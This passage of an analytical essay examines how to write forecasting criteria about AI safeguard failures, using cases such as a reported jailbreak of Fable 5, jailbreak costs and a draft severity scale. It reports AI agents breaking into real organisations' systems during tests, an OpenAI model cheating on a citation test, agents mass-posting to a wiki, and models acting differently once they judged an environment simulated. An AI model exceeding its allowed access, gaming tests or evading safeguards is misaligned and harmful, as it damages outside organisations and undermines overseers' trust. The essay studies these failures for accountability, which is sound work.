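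| Will anyone find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30? | No | People define "universal" differently |
| Will a known technique work for users on June 20? | No | Fable 5 had no users that day |
| Will a known technique work for users on July 2? | Probably No | The new filter misses a few attempts |

The first question would have been harder to resolve on June 12 than on June 30. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic called the finding a "potential" jailbreak, and a source told Axios that company officials had denied that it showed a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, Anthropic had acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, and a developer's own admission is about as good a confirmation as a resolver can get.

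But if the question had required output that could help an attacker, the admission wouldn't have settled it. The resolver would have had to choose between Anthropic's tests and the officials' unexplained judgement. Criteria for a question like this should therefore specify whether getting past a filter is enough.

On the second question, Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and that nobody had found one by June 30. FAR.AI later compared four leading models and also found none for Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost of finding one as more than $14,200, against roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

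This No is still provisional, because the same test found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. A question writer should either name the test or accept evidence from anyone, because the two versions of the question can easily have different answers.

The writer also has to define "universal". FAR.AI's threshold, three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, is more precise than Anthropic's "wide range" of harmful behaviour. But if requests to write malware made up half of the cyber domain, the threshold would exclude a technique that worked on all of them and on no other cyber request, even though some people would call that technique universal for malware.

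### When the model is offline

Nobody could use Fable 5 on June 20 because the government had forced it off the market over a failed safeguard, so no technique worked for users that day. But if the headline had been "Will Fable 5's safeguards hold on June 20?", the product's removal would seem to give a Yes.

Either answer helps someone judge how much risk the public faced that day, since an attacker can't use a model that nobody can reach, but it doesn't help them judge how good the safeguards were. The vulnerability was also unpatched in one sense, because users didn't get the new filter until July 1.

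If the question is about quality, the criteria could move the test to the first day the public can use the model again. They would also need a limit, such as 60 days, after which the question is annulled if the model hasn't returned. For Fable 5, the test would have moved to July 1, when Anthropic had already added the filter, so the result would not have measured the version that forecasters were assessing in early June. A question writer who cares about that version should instead use the last day it was available, June 12.

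The suspension also affects persistence thresholds. Users had access to the original Fable 5 for only about three days, but the new filter arrived 22 days after the model's release. A question with a seven-day threshold counted from release resolves No if it excludes the days the model was offline and Yes if it includes them.

Partial withdrawals are harder to resolve. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 could have stayed online for Americans. From June 26, some US organisations were using Mythos 5, the same underlying model, while Fable 5 was still offline. On June 28, a resolver could have answered "Is the model available?" either way. The criteria should name the product and the group of users who must have access.

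### When the filter blocks 99%

Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It adds that the model may give some information in the remaining cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

A tester who tried the technique once on July 2 would almost certainly have seen it fail. But if each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% in ten attempts and about 87% in 200. If a question resolves Yes after any success, the patch could therefore count as a failure even if Anthropic's figure is accurate. A threshold such as five successes in 100 attempts would avoid this.

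Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic said only that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which doesn't confirm the figure.

When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic says could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user who tried the reported technique on July 2 might therefore have received a similar answer from Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. This would count as a block in a question about Fable 5, but it might count as a failure in a question about what Anthropic's product gives its users.

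### Whether narrow failures should count

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new models. There is good evidence for the second point. The security company 0DIN reports that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). Franco (2026) ran a large automated test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and also concluded that even the best models can still be broken under sustained pressure.

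A question that counts any bypass of a new model would therefore often resolve Yes on release day, which makes it nearly useless for comparing models.

However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they concern high-risk subjects. An attacker who wants to break into one bank needs the model's help with that bank's software, and the jailbreak can provide it even if the same prompt fails for everything else. A jailbreak that allows many kinds of mildly unwanted behaviour could do much less damage.

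So counting only universal jailbreaks would exclude some of the worst failures, while counting every bypass would include mostly trivial ones. It is better to ask both how much harm the output could do and how many tasks the technique works on, which requires some way to measure severity.

### The draft severity scale

Software companies already have a common scale for security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of something similar for jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

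- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The highest score is 4, for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
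- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

The sum determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. The examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

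The assessor can raise the level but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that an output is severe on its own, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's concern. Another reason is that the developer can't fix the problem soon. A jailbreak that would take months to patch can therefore be given a higher level than an otherwise identical one that would take a day.

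The rating of Amazon's finding on this scale depends mostly on the point already in dispute. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in the report, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The level could be much higher if officials are right that it unlocked dangerous new capabilities. The scale at least shows that settling the matter would require testing whether the technique gets more out of Fable 5 than people can already get from other tools.

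### A baseline that moves

The draft measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment, so a jailbreak's severity level can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could have found it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that gets the same output today is CJS-0.

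This makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but is awkward for a question that runs for a year. Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits for Chrome in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Mythos. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability in Fable 5 would have given attackers much more before GLM-5.3 was available than afterwards.

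The chance of a high rating may therefore fall over the year even if Fable 5's safeguards don't improve. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. The most capable model can get a higher rating than a competitor's weaker model for an equally bad safeguard failure, just because the failure unlocks more capabilities.

It is also unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model should count as an existing tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest leading models that attackers can reach. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, a bypass of Fable 5 that produces the same help gives them little extra. But if jailbroken models count, one company's poor safeguards would lower the severity of every other company's failures.

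Discoverability can instead raise the rating. A technique that a researcher reports in confidence scores 0 on this criterion, and publishing it raises that score to the maximum. A question asking whether a jailbreak will reach CJS-2 could therefore resolve Yes because someone described the technique in a blog post.

A resolver could deal with most of this by fixing the date of the assessment. For example, the resolver could score each jailbreak as of the day its finder first reported it to the developer, and compare it only with models the public could use that day without a jailbreak. Later competitors and publicity would then make no difference. The criteria would also have to name the version of the scale and who applies it.

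Choosing that person may be the hardest part. As Resilient Cyber points out, people will have trouble believing a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. An assessor who can raise a level at their discretion can also decide how the question resolves. A panel with no stake in the result would be better, provided it can see the jailbreak, which a company may want to keep secret.

Resilient Cyber also warns that CVSS scores were a poor guide for deciding which software flaws to fix first, because they ignore where the software runs and whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, so a question about harm would need to specify the setting as well as the level.

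In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a successor framework. As Kumari describes in *Explained*, it uses nearly the same four criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, adds that each criterion is scored from 0 to 3 and that the baseline still changes. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

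A question written in July around CJS levels might therefore have to be resolved after the industry had moved to a different scale, with no official way to convert between them. For now, a question writer would do better to restate the individual criteria as plain conditions, such as "the technique produces a working exploit that none of these five models produces when asked directly".

### Whether the fix holds

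"The developer fixed the jailbreak" can mean at least three things: the reported prompt no longer works, reworded versions of it no longer work, or users can't get the same behaviour by any other route. Anthropic says its new filter targets the behaviour in Amazon's report, which suggests it aimed to block more than a few prompts. But its 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so the figure is evidence for the first kind of fix and perhaps the second, but not the third.

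Evidence on broader protection is encouraging but incomplete. Hall reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, so Anthropic evidently made progress against many techniques, not only the latest one. But the suspension cut short the testing of Fable 5, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Kumari cites Anthropic's results for its Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of filters that reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, but about 440 of the prompts still worked.

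Patches may also have a theoretical limit. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. If the proof is right, the answer to any question about whether a patch has made a model impossible to jailbreak is already no. Patches may still be useful, because a working prompt can be very expensive to find, as FAR.AI's costs suggest.

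Patches can also block legitimate work. Moussouris said in June that there was no way to stop Amazon's technique without making models worse at finding bugs and testing fixes. Anthropic's new filter seems to support her claim, since the company admits that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained that the first version of Fable 5 was too restrictive.

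These complaints may affect how long the patch lasts. Anthropic says it will keep refining the filter to reduce false alarms, and a less strict filter might let the reported technique through again. A test on July 2 therefore can't show that the technique will still fail in September. A question writer who wants to count only lasting fixes could schedule a second test, including some ordinary coding requests, after the next change to the filter.

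### Copies that a patch can't reach

Anthropic cut off all users' access to Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the government's letter, and later gave all of them the new filter at once. It could do this because the model runs only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. The developer of an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 can release a safer version but can't change or recall the copies that people already have.

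Users can also remove the safeguards from their own copies. Anthropic found that the official version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as its own models did. After Anthropic removed the safeguards, the refusal rate fell to 6%. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, and favours stricter regulation, so it had reasons to publicise the result. However, Tom's Hardware notes that modified copies of this kind are common online.

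The safeguards built into the download still matter because many organisations will run it unchanged, as Zico Kolter of the AI safety testing company Gray Swan points out in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. In its prompt injection test, attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

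For an open-weight model, the answer to "Will the safeguards fail by March 31?" is almost certainly Yes if modified copies count. If only the developer's official service counts, the question is much like one about Fable 5, and a patch can change the answer on a fixed date. A third version could cover only the unmodified download. A flaw in the March release stays in that release, and the developer's April release is a different product. Someone deciding whether to install the model needs this third version, while someone worried about misuse should assume that attackers will use whichever copy has the weakest safeguards.

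## Failures that become known late, and who decides that they happened

The Fable 5 dispute became public within days, so a resolver could follow both sides. Several other failures in 2026 stayed hidden for months. By the time the public heard about them, a relevant question could already have closed. The flaw was often fixed by then too, so outsiders couldn't check it.

Suppose three forecasting questions, one each about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, closed on June 30, 2026. Each asked whether any of the company's models, including those still in testing, would break into an outside organisation's computer systems by that date. The true answer was Yes for all three, but none of the break-ins was public yet.

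### Three break-ins before June 30

On June 18, US time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the case using emails that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The public learned of the breach on September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent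 hacks Medicare web portal*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), posted on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest case was in April. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*, Anthropic started looking on July 23, found the three cases a day later among 141,006 test runs, and told the organisations on July 27. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic hadn't noticed the incidents either.

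Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test conducted by Irregular, the security firm that had also built Anthropic's test environments. Irregular told Google in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*.

| Company | Break-in | Company learned | Public learned | Answer on June 30 | Answer six months later |
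|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 18 | By August 12 | September 24 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | From April | July 24 | July 30 | No | Yes |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 | No | Yes |

None of the companies seems to have known about its case on June 30, so a resolver who asked them that day would probably have got an honest No.

The later answers still depend on how the questions are worded. The OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and Anthropic had tested its models without classifiers or monitoring. Neither case would have counted if the questions had covered only products as the public uses them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told reporters only that the model wasn't its latest one. A question about a particular version, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, would therefore still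 have no clear answer six months later.

The repairs made both cases harder to check, because people who read about them in the news could no longer try to repeat them under the original conditions. The Medicare portal had been offline for nine days when Albanese announced the breach. Irregular said in September that it had resolved all known issues on its side "weeks ago", according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

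### Separate deadlines for the event and the evidence

The obvious remedy is to set a later deadline for the evidence than for the event. In a Polymarket question about a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, the earthquake had to happen before August, but the US Geological Survey had until August 7 to list it. This deadline was separate from the 24-hour wait for revisions. If the agency hadn't listed it by August 7, the market could use another credible source, according to Polymarket Guide.

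Polymarket's questions about US executive orders have a harsher default. They resolve No if the order doesn't appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, by noon the next day, even if the president signed it.

That default is tolerable for executive orders, which the government normally publishes. It would work poorly for AI failures, because a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. But every question has to close eventually, so its writer should at least make clear what a No means.

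Suppose forecasters think there is a 60% chance that a chatbot failed by June 30, and a 70% chance that the public would hear about such a failure by the evidence deadline. The question then has a 42% chance of resolving Yes. If it resolves No, there is still a 31% chance that the chatbot failed. If a later deadline raised the chance of the public hearing about a failure to 90%, the chance of a Yes would rise to 54%, and the chance that the chatbot failed despite a No would fall to 13%.

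Of the three break-ins, only Anthropic's would have counted under a deadline 60 days after June 30. A 90-day deadline would have included all three, the Medicare case by four days. Even six months can be too short. In October 2025, an OpenAI model cheated on a test of citing public data by uploading a file to a hosting service and then trying to cite it. OpenAI first disclosed this on September 16, 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A question that covered 2025 and allowed six months for evidence would have closed 11 weeks before the disclosure.

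Like the data on repair times, these lags leave out failures that are still secret, so they probably understate the problem. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which led both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records. Without that attack, the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three cases might still be unknown.

Forecasting should stop at the event deadline, even if the resolver waits for later reports. Otherwise, someone who reads about a failure after the deadline can raise their forecast to 99% and be scored as if they had predicted it.

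### The market that waited six months

Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* asked in which quarter the first ASL-3 model finished training. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for more dangerous models. Any credible research institution with access to such a model could provide the evidence. The creator promised to wait six months after the first qualifying disclosure before resolving the market, in case another model had qualified earlier.

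An Anthropic announcement in May 2025 started a six-month countdown, although it left open the possibility that the model was really ASL-2. The market's creator accepted the announcement provisionally. It would no longer have counted if Anthropic had reclassified the model within those six months. If somebody had reported an older model that qualified, the market would have used that model's date. The market resolved to "Other" on November 24 because the listed quarters ended with the first quarter of 2025.

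A similar wait would have helped a market on which company's model would be the first to break into an outside organisation. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its Hugging Face attack, and anyone resolving the market then would have picked OpenAI. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed a case from April, the earliest with a published date.

The method is less useful for questions about whether something will happen at all. The countdown begins with a disclosure, so without one the market never ends. The June 30 questions would need a fixed evidence deadline instead.

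### Whether later evidence can count

If the criteria don't mention late evidence, traders may argue about it after the deadline. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer, and if others dispute it, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA can vote on the outcome. In a market about the conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, traders disagreed over whether a qualifying strike had occurred. One hour before the vote, Polymarket's staff ruled that information published after the deadline could still be used.

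According to Polymarket Guide, many traders came to accept this, but some argued that a proposal should be judged by what people knew when it was submitted. The ruling also left open how the market should resolve. Two traders suggested a 50–50 split because the evidence was so uncertain.

Judging a proposal by the evidence available when it is made is fair to the proposer and protects traders from reversals, but it would work badly for AI failures. Someone could propose No on July 1, when there was no sign of any break-in, and the disclosures in July and September would come too late to count. The criteria could prevent this by allowing a Yes as soon as the evidence is solid but not allowing a No until the evidence deadline.

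### Choosing who decides

Resolvers can disagree even when they have the same evidence. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, Nicolás Maduro's government announced that he had won, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate had. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* compares how three platforms handled this:

- Polymarket's criteria made official information the primary source but also accepted "a consensus of credible reporting". The market resolved for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, after people had bet about $6 million.
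- Metaculus accepted the electoral council's results "or other credible sources", and resolved its question for Maduro.
- Manifold had a market that went by whoever the electoral council declared the winner, which meant Maduro.

Manifold's wording was the clearest, although it measured what the council said rather than who got the most votes. A question that accepts "the company's statement or credible reporting" has the same weakness as the other two. Google said the break-ins weren't a case of misalignment, its term for a model acting against its training or goals, because Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, replied that models were going beyond what they should do and carrying out actual cyberattacks. A question about whether Gemini would "behave as intended" could resolve either way, depending on whether the resolver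 agreed with Google or Cable.

Platform staff see many questions, so they are well placed to treat similar cases alike. But outsiders may not know how they decide. In the Thailand–Cambodia dispute, Polymarket's users complained that they knew little about the team that made the ruling, or even who was on it.

A vote of token holders brings in more people, some of whom will search hard for evidence, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Polymarket's markets on a Detroit motor race and New York's Democratic mayoral primary both accepted credible reporting as well as official results. Voters still insisted on the official result for the race, while the primary resolved on news reports without a dispute. Large token holders can also have a lot of influence, and people who argue over a resolution often have money at stake.

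The question's author knows best what the question was for. The ASL-3 market's author handled this role well, announcing within days how he or she would treat Anthropic's statement and what could change that. The criteria also provided for a one-week poll if people reasonably disagreed about which institutions were credible. The risk of letting the author decide is that a poor judgement may stand, because Manifold's moderators leave defensible resolutions alone.

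Named experts, such as the three that Pressman wanted for his jailbreak market, can evaluate technical evidence and may be able to see material that a company won't publish. Using them takes more time, and the question writer has to find people who have no stake in the outcome and will still be available a year later.

The developer knows more than any of them but has the strongest reason to deny that a failure occurred. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies contest the severity of jailbreaks even when an established testing organisation like FAR.AI reports them. So although a developer's admission can be enough to resolve a question as Yes, as it was for Fable 5, its denial is much weaker evidence for a No.

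For most questions about AI failures, staff could resolve the clear cases and refer the rest to two or three experts the question writer named in advance. The developer would supply records but have no vote.

### The wording and the purpose

Forecasters usually want the resolver to follow the exact wording, so that they don't have to guess what the question's writer meant. People who use the forecast care more about the question's purpose. In early 2020, a question about how many people would catch COVID-19 could easily have measured how fast countries produced tests instead. Likewise, a question about AI failures can measure how fast companies disclose them.

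A sensible compromise is to follow the wording when it is clear, even if the result misses the point, and to follow the writer's intent when the wording is ambiguous. If the question about OpenAI counts only break-ins that "the public knows about by June 30", the answer is No, even if the writer obviously cared about the break-ins themselves. If it counts any break-in "by June 30" and doesn't mention public knowledge, the writer's intent is a reason to wait before resolving it, and the Medicare breach makes the answer Yes.

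People disagree about whether wording is clear. Some commenters on the Venezuelan market thought official results obviously took precedence, since the criteria called them the primary source, yet the market resolved the other way. A resolver who dislikes an answer can call the wording ambiguous and appeal to intent. A small group that trusts its resolver may accept that, but thousands of strangers with money at stake probably won't.

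Adding detail to a question helps only up to a point. A question about whether Congress will pass a particular numbered bill is very precise, but it may resolve No even if Congress passes the same measures in another bill. A question about one published jailbreak prompt can have the same problem if a reworded version still works after the patch.

This may be a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects. In the discussion of the Venezuelan market, one commenter guessed that a third of Metaculus's AI questions and two thirds of Manifold's were ambiguous enough to shift a forecast by more than 10%. The same commenter thought that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious.

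Another commenter thought traders could allow for a 5% risk of an odd resolution in their prices. The reply was that a change in price would then be hard to interpret. If the forecast chance of a chatbot failure falls from 60% to 50%, forecasters may have learned something about the chatbot, or they may have heard that the resolver is strict about evidence. Annulling the question doesn't fully solve this either, because someone who has made linked bets on several markets can lose money when only some are annulled.

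The writer can reduce the uncertainty by stating the question's purpose next to the criteria. One sentence may be enough, such as "This question is about whether the break-in happened by June 30, whenever the public finds out." Polymarket Guide explains that voters consider how a reasonable participant would have understood a market when it opened. A written purpose is better evidence of that understanding than the voters' own recollections.

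### What only the developer can see

Persistence thresholds depend heavily on private records of when a failure started and ended. Irregular told the AI companies about its faulty test environment in late July, and by September 19 it had said only that the repairs were finished "weeks ago". With only that information, a question that allowed 30 days from the warning could resolve either Yes or No.

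Companies also decide whether the public hears about a failure. Google thought its break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. OpenAI kept quiet about roughly 17,000 posts its agents had written on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, until outside researchers published a report on them. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but the code's reporting deadlines don't cover this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

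In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company's investigators assess whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* says that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these, so it might not have become public any sooner under the new rules.

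OpenAI later promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but it gave no deadline. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the review behind the Medicare discovery had covered 50 petabytes of data, and admitted that the company should have been much faster. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI also lets affected organisations choose whether to be named. If they decline, it publishes only a general account, which may be too vague for a resolver to use.

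The victim may want to delay publication as well. A week after OpenAI's email, the head of information security at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak may have signed away the right to discuss it. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing the jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". If a company confirmed a serious jailbreak, paid the researcher and patched it, but nobody ever disclosed it, a question about it would still resolve No, however late the deadline for evidence.

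Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They also want companies to publish the standards they use to grade jailbreaks, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic's approach to cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is already closer to this. Researchers sign no such agreement and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

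The independent organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would not only publish repair times but also act as a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would grade them by one standard and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw before researchers could publish. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

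A clearinghouse would help forecasting mainly by keeping a record, outside the developer's control, of when failures were reported and fixed. A question writer could also set the evidence deadline just after the repair period ends. But the clearinghouse would depend on companies taking part, and some may not want to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may not even acknowledge a report, for fear that the record will later help someone sue it. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks also wouldn't have revealed the Medicare breach, which no outside researcher had reported.

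### Evidence worth saving

Until something like this exists, whoever finds a failure should save enough information for a stranger to judge it months later. They should first record the exact version of the model, the interface and the settings. Google's refusal to name its model shows how important this can be.

The date needs a time and a time zone. The Medicare breach happened on June 18 in the United States and between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia. If a question closed at the end of June 18, its answer would depend on which time zone the resolver used. Polymarket has had this problem with a market on airline evacuations, where a trader proposed No just after midnight in New York, when it was still the previous evening in Hawaii.

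The full transcript matters more than a screenshot of the worst answer. It should include the system prompt, every tool the model used and any failed attempts. In Anthropic's tests, an older model continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest one stopped when it recognised this. Google says that Gemini also stopped. Outsiders would need the transcripts to check either company's account, and whether the model continued or stopped could decide a question about whether it knowingly attacked a real company.

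If the transcript contains dangerous instructions, the researcher can give it to a trusted third party and publish only its cryptographic hash. A tester can do the same with a secret list of prompts.

Somebody else should also use their own account to reproduce the failure before the developer patches it. This is harder for agents, because the original conditions included real computers that nobody may attack again. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of one of its models' break-ins. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the company was cautious about applying the results to the real world.

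When nobody can safely repeat a failure, a second set of records is the best substitute. Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers investigating the wiki posts rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Server logs and edit histories don't last forever, so anyone who expects a dispute should ask the affected organisation to keep them.

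## The view that several questions should replace one

The fourth position is that question writers should stop looking for the right rule and ask separately whether a safeguard failed, how long the failure lasted and how serious it was. People who ask about a failure usually want to know all three, and a single Yes or No has to combine them. Readers could not tell from either answer about the phishing flaw that the company fixed it within four days.

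Metaculus also suggests using several questions when a subject fails the clairvoyance test. Instead of asking whether the US will decline as a world power, a writer could ask whether it will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency.

Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers care about questions like whether China will become more aggressive, which are too vague to score. Questions that can be scored, such as whether there will be a clash around certain islands, each matter only a little. He proposes asking a cluster of these narrower questions that together bear on the big one. Similarly, "Are this chatbot's safeguards any good?" is too vague to score, and a question about one jailbreak is too narrow to answer it.

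### Three ways to split the question

The simplest design is a set of yes-or-no questions with shared definitions. For the phishing chatbot in March, the set could be:

- Will the chatbot write a phishing email?
- Will a reported phishing flaw stay open for more than seven days?
- Will a reported phishing flaw still be open on March 31?
- Will one technique work on at least three quarters of a fixed list of phishing requests?

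The first answer is Yes, the next two are No, and the last depends on the researcher's prompt. Anyone reading the four answers can see that the chatbot failed and the company repaired it quickly.

Metaculus can put such a set on one page as a "question group". According to Metaculus, it scores each question in a group separately, and forecasters can skip any of them. The platform doesn't force the forecasts to be consistent. The crowd could give a 20% chance of any failure and a 25% chance of one lasting more than seven days, even though the second can't be more likely than the first. Having both on one page makes the mistake easier to spot.

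The answers are also closely related. If nobody finds a flaw, all four questions resolve No, and a forecaster who expected a flaw gets four bad scores for one misjudgement. A tournament could instead average the four scores and count the result as the score for one question.

A numerical question measures the failure instead of comparing it with a threshold. For example, forecasters could predict how many days in March a reported phishing flaw will be open. On Metaculus, they would spread their probability over a range from 0 to 31 days.

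"Days" needs a definition. The company fixed the phishing flaw four days after its discovery on March 10, but the flaw was open on five calendar dates. Counting hours avoids this ambiguity if the records are precise enough. If they aren't, the writer could adapt Metaculus' default for date questions and use the midpoint of the uncertain period. If a company says only that it fixed a flaw between March 14 and March 20, the resolver would use March 17.

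Like a fixed-date forecast, a total number of days doesn't distinguish frequent failures from slow repairs. For the invented chatbot with six failures a year, halving either the number of failures or the repair time would reduce the average total from about 54 days a year to about 28. The writer could also ask for the number of failures.

A conditional question separates the two more directly. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a "child" question that forecasters answer twice, once for each possible outcome of a "parent" question. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the parent outcome that happens and annuls the other.

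For a safeguard, the parent question could be whether anyone will report a qualifying failure by March 31. The child question could be "Will a reported failure stay open for more than 14 days?", which resolves No if nobody reports one. This works better than asking whether the company will fix the failure within 14 days, which has no answer if there is nothing to fix. Only the child forecast that assumes a failure has been reported is of interest.

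Suppose forecasters see a 12% chance that a failure in a company's safeguard will be reported and then stay unpatched past a set deadline. That forecast could combine a 60% chance of a report with a 20% chance that the fix will then be slow, or a 15% chance of a report with an 80% chance of a slow fix. A company whose safeguards fail often but are usually fixed quickly could therefore get the same forecast as one whose safeguards rarely fail but are usually fixed slowly.

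Metaculus later allowed numerical child questions, so forecasters could also predict how many days a fix would take if somebody reported a failure. But if the parent question is unlikely to resolve yes, most of their effort is wasted. With only a 15% chance of a report, the platform will annul the forecast of the repair time 85% of the time.

### Sample criteria for a compliance question

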